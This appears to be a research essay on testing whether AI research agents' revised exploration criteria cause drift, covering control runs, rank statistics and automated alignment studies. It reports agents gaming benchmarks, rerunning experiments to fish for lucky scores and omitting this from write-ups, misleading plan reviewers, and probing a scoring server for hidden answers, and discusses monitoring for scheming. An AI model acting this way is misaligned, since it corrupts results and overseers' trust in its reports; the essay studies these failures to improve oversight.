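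Omissions like these could easily distort an exploration criterion. Suppose ten experiments with a new approach fail because a data file is missing, and the log shows only ten experiments without improvement. Lowering the weight on novelty would then seem sensible. The quirk in KernelBench that gave working GPU programs a zero posed a similar risk. On a second task, it affected seven of Organon's first eight programs, one of which, once corrected, ran 12.44 times as fast as the standard version. If the log had recorded the scores but not their cause, abandoning some very fast designs would have seemed reasonable.

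Software can detect some omissions by counting. Since even failed attempts count against Organon's budget, the number of records should match the number of units spent. On one contest problem, a missing record led the agent to a setup error that had used up an attempt. Counting won't detect an obstacle left out of an existing record. A required field for what went wrong would help a little, since an agent omitting an obstacle would have to write "nothing", and a false statement is easier to check than a blank. The field wouldn't stop exaggeration, which the research group Epoch AI found in agents' write-ups of their own research.

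### Who reads the log

A median Organon run has eleven revisions. Reading an entry the length of the sample for each one takes less than ten minutes, but checking the entries against the underlying work takes far longer. On one task, Organon stored up to 6,000 characters of each worker's report. For 100 attempts, that is up to about 100,000 words, which would take nearly seven hours to read at 250 words a minute. If each of the 30,000 or so agents on Anthropic's main internal platform wrote one 150-word entry a day, reading the entries alone would take nearly 40 people working full-time.

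The control software can use simple calculations to choose which entries people read first. It can put an entry at the top if the prediction failed, if the ranking changed a lot, or if the workers' instructions didn't match the stated plan. None of this requires judging whether the agent's reasons are good.

Another language model can summarise the rest. Some evidence suggests that it needn't be as capable as the agent. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, found that GPT-4o could usefully monitor the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, for reward hacking in coding tasks. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at actions and outputs. However, both models are now well behind the leading ones, and this kind of monitor depends on the reasoning containing signs of the hack.

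The main objection is that the summariser may have the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose 100 entries are misleading and one summariser misses 20 of them. If a second summariser has the same error rate and its mistakes are independent, both would miss about 4 entries, but if it makes the same mistakes, both would miss all 20. Using a model from another developer may reduce the overlap, but the OpenAI result is not evidence of this because both models came from OpenAI.

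The summariser's input matters at least as much as the choice of model. If it is given only the agent's description of the AHC025 rule, even an excellent summariser will report that the agent keeps its best programs. If it is also given the survival records, it may detect that the best programs are gone. Summaries can also fail because of simple mistakes in how they are built. On a problem about planning a cleaning route, Organon built its digest from the first line of each worker's report. That line was always the same introductory text, so the digest contained nothing useful until the agent noticed the problem.

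Organon's agent found the reversed survival rule in its own records, so self-checking can be useful despite shared blind spots. But the agent never found the sign error in its rule for comparing gains in accuracy and speed. People should therefore compare some summaries with the raw records, choosing the entries at random so that the summariser doesn't determine what they see. If 10% of summaries are misleading, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one. The reader may still fail to recognise it, since people miss sign errors too.

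## Testing whether a revised criterion is better

A revision log can record what an agent changed and why, but it can't establish whether the new criterion picks better experiments. By the definition of drift, that depends on V(c) and V(c′), how well the rest of the run would serve its purpose under the old and new criteria. An agent normally finishes its run under only one criterion, so testers have to estimate V for the other. They can run the old criterion alongside the new one, rank the same proposals under both, replay both on past searches, or compare the choices each criterion makes with later outcomes or with experts' choices. These tests differ greatly in the resources they need, and the tests that need fewer mostly measure something other than V.

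### Running the old criterion alongside the new one

The most direct test is a control run. The control software saves the agent's state just before the revision and later starts two branches from it. One branch keeps the original criterion c, the other adopts the revised criterion c′, and neither may revise again. Both have the same model, evaluator, tools and remaining budget, so a consistent difference between them must come from the revision.

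The fixed policy in the Dream-RSI experiments and the version of SAGA with frozen objectives are baselines that never change. Comparing against them shows whether the ability to revise helped over a whole run, but not which revisions helped, because the gains from ten good revisions could easily hide the harm from a bad one.

Testers can learn little from one pair of branches, because two runs under the same criterion also differ. Suppose c′ improves the final result by one standard deviation of this run-to-run variation, which is a large effect. If results follow a normal distribution, the branch with c′ still has the worse result in 24% of pairs. Organon and SwarmResearch ran each task once, so any one of their results could be due to chance.

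Testers also need to score the branches on a measure that comes from neither criterion. If c′ gives more weight to novelty and the testers measure novelty, c′ wins almost by definition. A held-out test, which the agent neither sees nor optimises for, avoids this. If nobody can write such a test, people have to judge the results without knowing which branch produced them.

### Ranking the same proposals twice

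Re-ranking needs no new experiments. Testers keep a fixed set of proposals and a saved copy of the agent's history, and have both criteria rank the set. Say the old criterion ranks five proposals A B C D E and the new one ranks them B A C E D. Five proposals form ten pairs. Two of them, A–B and D–E, have changed order, and the other eight have not. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number reversed, divided by the total:

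τ = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings have −1, and unrelated ones average 0. The earlier calculation of accumulated revisions used the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, which is (1 + τ)/2, or 80% here.

Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings measures how much a revision changed the order, not whether the new order is more accurate. Suppose a revision changes the ranking from A B C D E to B A C E D, which gives a τ of 0.6. If the true order of value is B A C E D, the revision corrected two mistakes. If it is A B C D E, the revision introduced two. If it is A B C E D, the revision corrected one and introduced one. τ is the same in all three cases. It also counts every pair equally, although for an agent that can run only one experiment, only the swap of A and B affects which experiment it runs.

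A test needs more than the five proposals used in the example. Two random rankings of five items have a τ of 0.6 or more 12% of the time, but with 30 items this almost never happens. If the criterion is a language model's judgment, testers should also rank the proposals twice with the old criterion. If those two rankings have a τ of only 0.7, a τ of 0.6 between the old and new criteria may be mostly noise. The set should also include proposals from outside the agent's current line of work, because two criteria can rank small refinements similarly but rank other proposals very differently.

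Re-ranking is cheap enough to do at every revision, so its best use is probably to decide which revisions deserve a control run.

### Replaying recorded searches

In a replay like Dream-RSI's, testers apply the new criterion to a past search and look up the results of the experiments it would have chosen. Suppose the agent had 100 proposals and ran the 20 that the old criterion, c, ranked highest. If the new criterion, c′, would have picked 8 of those 20 and 12 others, the record has results for the 8 but not for the 12, so the replay can't show whether those 12 were better than the ones c chose instead.

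Random experiments help to fill the gap. If the agent had also run 20 of the remaining 80 proposals, chosen at random, the record would include about 3 of the missing 12, but the agent would have run twice as many experiments. Automation makes such records easier to produce. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implements hundreds of model-generated ideas for training language models and runs them in parallel. Testers could use results like those to check whether a criterion ranks the ideas that worked above those that didn't.

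A good experiment leads to new proposals, but if nobody ran the experiment, the record can't contain its follow-ups. Replay therefore tends to undervalue criteria that open up new directions, even with a complete set of results for existing proposals.

### Rediscovering known mathematics

Another approach is to check whether a criterion leads an agent to results that people already know to be good. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program defines concepts, states conjectures and tries to prove them, much as AM explored concepts and conjectures. A language model writes short Python programs that rate how interesting each concept is, and improves them over many generations. Each rating program guides a search and earns a point for every concept the search reaches on a fixed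 list of well-known ones.

The evolved programs did notably better than hand-written measures in elementary number theory and finite fields. This is stronger evidence than a re-ranking because it depends on which concepts a criterion leads to, as well as how it orders them. But the test gives no credit for valuable concepts outside its list, so it couldn't distinguish a criterion that found new mathematics from one that found worthless concepts.

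### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff compared criteria with experts' choices, using 237,115 theorems in Mathlib. People single out some of these theorems in three ways. Contributors mark 3,205 as main results in the documentation. Curators put some on lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems. Some also have names in the library's comments, such as Fermat's little theorem.

The measure of agreement is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a criterion ranks a randomly chosen theorem that people singled out above a randomly chosen one that they didn't. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Gangloff compared theorems only within the same subfield, so that a criterion couldn't score well just by favoring subfields with more main results.

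| What the ranking uses | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of proof length to statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| How much later results use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features known once someone has proved the theorem | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Those features and the judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

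The comparison in the table is a little unfair to the judge, because the features include information about the proof, which the judge did not see. Gangloff also ran a test on about 24,000 theorems in which the judge saw the proof. The judge then roughly tied with the features on main results and named theorems, and beat them by 0.045 on curated lists. Gangloff attributes that lead to the judge's knowledge of which results people teach and treat as landmarks. Combining the judge with the features still helped.

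Adding information about later use to the features changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. This is encouraging for research agents, which have to judge a theorem before anyone has used it.

A criterion with a respectable AUROC can still produce a poor shortlist. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.783 would mean that the top 1.1% of the library, about 2,700 theorems, contained about 360 main results. That is 13%, compared with 1.4% in the whole library. An agent that can follow up only its highest-ranked ideas would gain a lot from this criterion, but most of its choices would still be theorems that nobody had marked.

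Gangloff then tested how far the three groups share one taste. A single set of weights on the features ranked main results with an AUROC of 0.758, while weights fitted to main results alone reached 0.783. Since chance is 0.5, the shared weights keep

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%

of the above-chance signal. They keep 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems. The groups mostly pick different theorems, so what they share is a preference for a certain kind of theorem, typically one whose proof is long for its statement and draws on a deep chain of earlier results. Giving each subfield its own weights made predictions slightly worse. Individual authors do have stable tastes of their own, but these are small compared with what they share.

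Many of these theorems were famous long before the study, so a criterion could score well by measuring reputation. To check this, Gangloff trained a model on the curated lists as they stood at four dates in 2024 and 2025, and ranked the theorems that were not yet on them. Theorems that curators added later had a median rank between the 87th and 89th percentiles. But the additions include classics such as Roth's theorem, so the test mostly measures how well the model predicts when curators will add classics, which is much easier than predicting how mathematics will develop.

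Citations are a harder test. In 4,244 research papers, Gangloff predicted which numbered results later papers would cite. Predictions using the features and the judge together had an AUROC of 0.601. Predictions using choices made by the papers' authors, such as whether they stated a result in the introduction, had an AUROC of 0.625, and adding the features and the judge raised it by 0.025.

The language models' memory of the papers doesn't seem to explain the predictions. On 1,418 papers that appeared after the models were released, weights fitted to papers from 2010 to 2018 predicted which results authors would put in their introductions with an AUROC of 0.587. Weights fitted to the new papers did only slightly better, at 0.590. Taste seems to be stable from one decade to the next, but these features capture only a small part of it in ordinary papers, where most links between results are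 implicit.

### Past taste as a standard for discovery

The case for using a community's past choices is that there are many of them and people made them without any particular agent in mind. Weights learned from these choices also carry over to some extent between communities. Weights learned from Mathlib predicted a list of 100 famous theorems in Metamath, which has a different logic and different contributors, almost as well as weights learned from Metamath itself (0.769 against 0.778).

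However, the standard is weakest for definitions, and exploring agents need it most there because they invent new ones. Gangloff's features identified Mathlib's main definitions with an AUROC of only 0.609. The amount of later use was a better guide, at 0.677, but an agent can't know how much a definition it has just invented will be used.

Agents must also choose between close variants of an idea. Gangloff had a language model write variants of 1,467 theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions, and ranked each real theorem against its variants. The features put the real theorem first in 55% of groups. Most of that success came from features that measured how predictable the statement was from the text before it in the file. People write that text to lead up to the theorem, so these features contained hindsight. Without them, the real theorem came first in 33% of groups, compared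 with 21% for random choice, and even this small advantage didn't carry over to new types of variant. Other tests that rely on records can go wrong in the same way, because people often write or tidy up the record after they know the outcome.

An agent might also optimise for the standard itself. The shared weights favour proofs that are long relative to their statements, so an agent rewarded for agreeing with them could pad its proofs.

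A more fundamental objection to testing criteria by their agreement with experts is that important discoveries sometimes change people's taste. EURISKO's fleet of 96 small ships went against the opinion of the game's designers and won. A test based on agreement with those designers would have rejected the criteria that produced the fleet. But most departures from expert taste are not discoveries, and EURISKO's fleet could be tested in a tournament.

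Agreement with past choices therefore seems more useful for flagging revisions to investigate than as a target to optimize. If a revision lowers a criterion's AUROC on established theorems from 0.78 to 0.60, someone should find out why, though there may be a good reason. A criterion whose AUROC stays at 0.78 could still be useless in a field the agent has just opened up.

### Tests on whole research projects

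Deciding what to do next over several days is a much broader skill than ranking finished theorems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this broader skill by giving agents the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other asked for a way to detect when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra computing time for experiments. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference reviewers would.

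The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, and their initial ideas resembled the authors' own. The agents went wrong in deciding which ideas to pursue. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5 hours, when its first approach gave some basic positive results. One of the original authors observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

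The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours based on weak experiments, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It had 110 hours left. This looks a lot like criterion drift, because the agent replaced a hard question with one it could answer. But the task required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, which may have pushed it towards a negative result.

Both agents could also use an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. It never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. It's hard to know how good the stricter reviewer was, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts. For the same reason,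 a test of criterion revisions needs to include both good and bad revisions.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. No agent ran with a frozen criterion, so the study is evidence about the agents' overall research judgment, not about whether revising their criteria made it worse.

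*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI measured AI-invented training methods against a human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to invent a better way of training a language model. The comparison was with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may help to explain its poor result.

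The agents' own accounts made the results look better. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left them out. On average, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat that method's true mean by about 1.5 standard deviations. A fair control run therefore gives both branches the same number of attempts and compares averages. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about training image classifiers quickly, measures each solution 200 times to deal with the noise.

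Newer models probably already knew the human method from their training data. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several negative experiments, even though the method works. A few early failures under a new criterion are therefore weak evidence against the criterion, because the agent may have chosen a good idea and implemented it badly.

Differences between models can also outweigh the effect of a revision. Prime Intellect tested models on an AI research task with a clear score and found that they differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. If a developer upgrades the model and revises the criterion at the same time, a better score is almost no evidence that the revision helped.

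### When agents suspect a test

All these results could mislead if agents behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, and acknowledge that this could have affected the agents' behaviour.

A model that suspects it is being tested may not act on the suspicion. If it suspects a test just as often during ordinary work, the suspicion doesn't help it tell tests from real use. But if an agent keeps to a cautious criterion whenever it suspects a test and revises more freely otherwise, a control run could correctly show no drift in the test and still be badly misleading about the agent's everyday work.

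Testers can't easily solve this by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test. If the model mentioned one in 90% of runs, only 10 of every 100 would remain, and the model could have suspected a test in those too without writing it down. Kirgis and colleagues argue that hiding a test from capable models is becoming infeasible, and that being open about it let them specify the task precisely. Their argument is reasonable for measuring the best an agent can do, but less so for finding out how it chooses when nobody seems to be checking.

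Real work provides better starting points for these tests than artificial tasks, which can reveal to the agent that it is being tested. If the control software routinely saves the state of ordinary runs, testers can later branch some of them, so that both branches start from a genuine history. The agent might still notice something odd, such as a clock that has jumped forward by a week. Re-ranking and replay are safer in this respect if the criterion is a formula, which gives the same ranking whoever runs it, but not if the criterion is a language model's judgment.

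Testing before deployment is only one part of oversight, which in the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also includes monitoring during use and investigating incidents afterwards.

### The smallest experiment that would detect drift

The smallest useful experiment tests one revision on one task that takes little compute. Its two arms both branch from the state saved just before the revision. The branches in one arm keep the original criterion, those in the other use the revised one, and no branch can revise its criterion further. The main measure is the held-out score of the result that each branch submits. The task should leave room for improvement, because if every branch reaches the same maximum, the scores can't distinguish the criteria.

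Before starting the experiment, the testers use each criterion to rank a fixed set of 30 proposals. If the rank correlation τ between the two rankings is close to 1, the two arms are nearly identical and the experiment probably isn't worth running.

Fifteen branches per arm are enough to detect a large effect. The testers compare each original branch with each revised one, which makes 225 comparisons, and count how many the original wins. This share is the AUROC for telling the two arms apart by their scores. If the revision made no difference, the original would win 153 or more comparisons less than 5% of the time. If the revision lowered results by one standard deviation, the original would win 76% of comparisons on average and reach 153 about four times in five. The testers should write down the threshold of 153 in advance and treat any result that reaches it as evidence of drift.

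A result below 153 wouldn't show that the revision was harmless, because detecting drift of half a standard deviation takes more than 50 branches per arm. The held-out test might also fail to pick up bad research choices at all. Running five extra branches with a deliberately scrambled criterion would help check this, since they should do clearly worse than the originals.

This design tests a single revision. To learn whether an agent's revisions tend to be drift, testers could take one revision from each of 23 runs and start one pair of branches from each. The revised branch would lose at least 16 of the 23 pairs by chance just under 5% of the time, so that many losses would suggest drift. An agent whose revisions lose three times out of four would reach that threshold in 80% of experiments like this.

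EurekAgent spent at most $11 a run on packing circles. At that rate, the 30 branches of the basic experiment would cost at most $330. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents budgets of $3,000. With those budgets, the 30 branches could cost $90,000, and an expert would have to grade 30 papers.

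## Keeping automated alignment research on target

An automated alignment researcher often has no task evaluator for its real goal, which is for a capable system to behave well when it could do serious harm. Nobody can safely put a system in that position to test it. The agent therefore works on proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on smaller models and measurements of a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much the results reveal about the system people plan to use.

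### How honest research could mislead

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that research agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none tries to sabotage the work. They imagine a chain in which each generation of agents studies whether the next is scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys that generation, which then helps assess its successor.

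Their argument starts from what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph meets only the first condition, because it is hard to write down a rule for it but people do it reliably. Deciding how much an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a much larger one is also fuzzy, and there is little reason to think that people do it well. Even experts can misjudge evidence, as physicists did for much of the nineteenth century when they widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence.

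The next premise is that agents will make errors on these tasks that reviewers don't notice. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be those that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Human research contains many errors too, but later work usually corrects them. In alignment, the correction might come only after a developer has deployed a dangerous system based on the mistaken research.

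An assessment can also go wrong even when every paper behind it is correct, because the papers may share an assumption. Suppose the chance that a new agent is scheming is 20% before any research, and ten papers then report reassuring results. Each result is twice as likely if the agent is harmless as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose all ten use the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent produces reassuring results just as often as a harmless one. Given that risk, the chance of scheming falls only to about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher than if the papers were independent.

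Ten more papers based on the same theory would leave the chance at about 1 in 41, while a single equally strong paper that didn't depend on the theory would cut it to 1 in 80. So the agent's choice of what to study matters a great deal, even though all the papers look equally good on their own.

The objection that people will trust AI-generated research less, so the main problem will be wasted effort rather than overconfidence, is probably right to some extent. But a reader who discounts each paper separately can still be badly overconfident. If the reader treats each of the ten results as only 1.5 times as likely from a harmless agent, the estimate is about 1 in 230, which is still far too low. To correct for this, the reader would need to know which assumptions the papers share, and some of those may have gone unnoticed.

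The argument is also more worrying for future systems than for current ones. *Alignment is not solved*, a more optimistic post about today's models, points out that people can still read and understand these models' outputs. But it says that with superhuman models, the work would feel like optimising for a test that people can't inspect and don't fully trust.

### Why choosing directions is hard to supervise

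Bowkis and colleagues mention in a footnote that steering a body of research is a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, which involves judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. When agents use an exploration criterion to rank proposals by whether they are worth pursuing, the ranking also determines the breadth of the research by default, because only the top-ranked proposals are pursued.

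If they are right, a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a revision was good. Suppose half of all revisions are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Then 40% of the approved revisions are bad.

The errors also affect more of the research as agents take over more of it. In the early stage that Bowkis and colleagues describe, people set the targets and agents optimise for them. Later, agents invent the metrics and propose the research directions, while people act more like a funding body that reviews results and allocates resources. A flaw in an agent's metric then affects all the research that optimises for it. An agent that revises its exploration criterion in the early stage changes only how it pursues a target, but once it also sets the metrics, a revision can change what counts as progress.

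This means that an outside check is harder to get in alignment than in most other fields, and an agent with a mistaken criterion needs one to discover its mistake. It doesn't show that people should keep the criterion fixed, because whoever wrote the original criterion was also steering research, and human judgment is no more reliable when it comes before the run.

### Ten alignment failures that can be measured

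Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, avoided much of this difficulty by choosing problems that already had public benchmarks. Their study, which Anthropic released in August 2026, covers ten failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth).

Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, ranked a few possible training methods and wrote up its top choice. It then trained a small open model with that method for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

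share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. If a method closes none of the gap on one benchmark, the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore gains little by neglecting a difficult benchmark.

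The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues then audited selected methods with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour over one, three or five turns of conversation. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

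The system rejected methods that clearly harmed general abilities, but its tests could detect only large losses. All ten reported methods had the side effect of lowering the model's score on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline was 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea.

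On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while methods from six human researchers averaged 20%. This comparison exaggerates the difference in ability, because it sets the result of more than 150 attempts against the average of single attempts. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The researchers also never saw a score, so they could not fix a method that almost worked.

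The two best ideas on deception were very similar. Both train the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question. The agents' version adds pairs of examples that differ only in whether they contain a true or a false statement, so the model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one instead of contradicting everything it reads.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether people could improve the agents' search by giving them a starting point. In 30 runs, the agents were given a human-written idea to implement first and then build on, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This is decent evidence that current agents don't need help finding a training method for a well-measured failure. But both groups began with a survey of the human research literature, so the result doesn't show that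 agents can do without people's ideas altogether.

A monitor flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent reran an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans (some attempts fell into more than one group). Only one flagged attempt, a rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method.

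These figures include only the cheating that the monitor found. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The rate might therefore be a poor guide to what a more determined agent would do.

### What people had already chosen

People had chosen which failures to reduce and how to measure them, and the agents decided how to reduce each one. For each proposed benchmark, the researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that it measured the intended behaviour. They also chose the held-out benchmarks and the checks for side effects.

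Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means it made the model worse. These agents were as capable as the others, and their method failed to generalise because they had a narrower target.

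In a week-long run on a larger model, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring model reached 48.02, but the system's checks rejected it for refusing too many harmless requests. The best model that passed scored 21.61. People had added the check on refusals because they expected this problem. Without it, the agents would have appeared to do more than twice as well by making the model less useful.

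In one of the study's smaller experiments, Chen and colleagues changed the exploration criterion so that an agent could try an idea only after a language-model judge rated it sufficiently surprising. On power seeking, the new rule matched the old one on the benchmarks, and the resulting model was much safer in the audit. On sycophancy, the new rule did better on the benchmarks but worse in the audit. Judged by benchmarks alone, the change would have looked more successful on sycophancy, where it did harm. With only one run for each failure, this could be chance, but a check on a revised criterion needs to detect this kind of disagreement between benchmarks and audit.

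*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first version of the study, stated that an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works. The later version refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance. That wording is more accurate, because fallible people chose the benchmarks. The study is good evidence that agents can make progress towards a target people have carefully selected, but it does not show whether agents could select a good target themselves.

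### The earlier weak-to-strong experiment

In the April 2026 project mentioned at the start, people likewise chose the problem and the score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who must one day supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

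Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five more days and cost about $18,000.

People also set loose research directions. For example, they suggested that one agent use tools for examining a model's internal workings and that another try giving some training examples more weight. Without these suggestions, the agents soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the model on its own outputs, and made much less progress. Even the agents without suggestions, however, recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers had, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

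This seems to conflict with the August study, in which human ideas made no difference. The reason may be that the April suggestions were vague enough for each agent to keep developing its own approach, while the August ideas were complete methods. In one August experiment, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas for resisting jailbreaks. They measured variety in bits, where 0 means all recent methods belong to one family and 3 means they are spread evenly over eight. The team started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, both kinds of team were near 0.4.

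Benchmark scores kept rising despite the narrowing, but it could be a problem for a safety assessment. In the August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A hundred successes with variations of one technique are much weaker evidence than they seem, because they could all fail for the same reason.

The methods from April had mixed success outside their original task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another leading method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods with Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, within the noise. They suspect they set up the trial poorly, and a single attempt can't show whether the method works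 on those systems.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. The correct answers were on a separate server that the agents couldn't access, but the agents could submit predictions and receive a score as often as they liked. An agent could change its prediction for one question and work out the right answer from whether the score went up. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was around ten for hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

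### Where a changed criterion can be checked

The categories in *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) help show which revisions people can check. Empirical research designs and runs experiments using a given notion of alignment. Conceptual research tries to improve that notion, and includes deciding what to measure. Direct work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data.

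Criterion revisions are easiest to check in empirical research, because the target stays the same. Suppose an agent working on sycophancy decides to favour experiments with new training objectives over experiments with new data. Chen and colleagues found that agents closed 4.5% of the gap when they could build any data but had to use one standard objective, 18.7% when they could also use one additional type of objective, and 26.4% when they had no restrictions. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the revision would be a good one.

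Conceptual research has no comparable test. If an agent starts to favour work on a new definition of deception, a benchmark based on the old definition can't show whether the new one is better, and one based on the new definition will tend to favour it. Cotton-Barratt thinks this work is harder to automate because it has no verifiable signal of progress. He counts designing metrics as conceptual for the same reason, although researchers usually do it alongside experiments.

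Testing revised criteria on past research is a partial check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes and code from a research project that finished after the model's training data ends, and testing how well it continues the work. Testers could do this with the old and new criteria and see which leads more often to the directions that later proved useful. This would work best for questions that people have since settled, which may not include the most important ones in alignment.

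Direct work falls in between, because people can measure the system's behaviour before and after a change, but only in situations they can test. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. But the score came from the type of audit that Sonnet 5 had been optimising for, so it is weaker evidence than a held-out test. A mistaken criterion could also do more damage here, because the work changes a system that people may later use.

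Cotton-Barratt expects automated empirical research to arrive early because it needs much the same abilities as research on making AI more capable. He argues that people will more urgently need to specify good targets if agents can soon run vast numbers of alignment experiments but can't reliably choose what to measure.

### An agent told to reduce deception

A hypothetical agent has 1,000 hours of computing time and an instruction to reduce deception in language models. It can run two kinds of experiment. A quick one takes half an hour and tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a user pressures it in a short conversation. A long one takes 48 hours and tests whether a model hides its failures while working on a large project. The agent's original criterion ranks experiments by how much they are likely to reduce deception in either setting.

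After 200 hours, a third of the quick experiments have raised the score on a deception benchmark, while the four long ones have been inconclusive. The agent revises its criterion to rank experiments by expected benchmark gain per hour. A quick, half-hour experiment with an expected gain of one point now gets a 2. Long experiments that don't affect the benchmark get a 0, so the agent stops running them.

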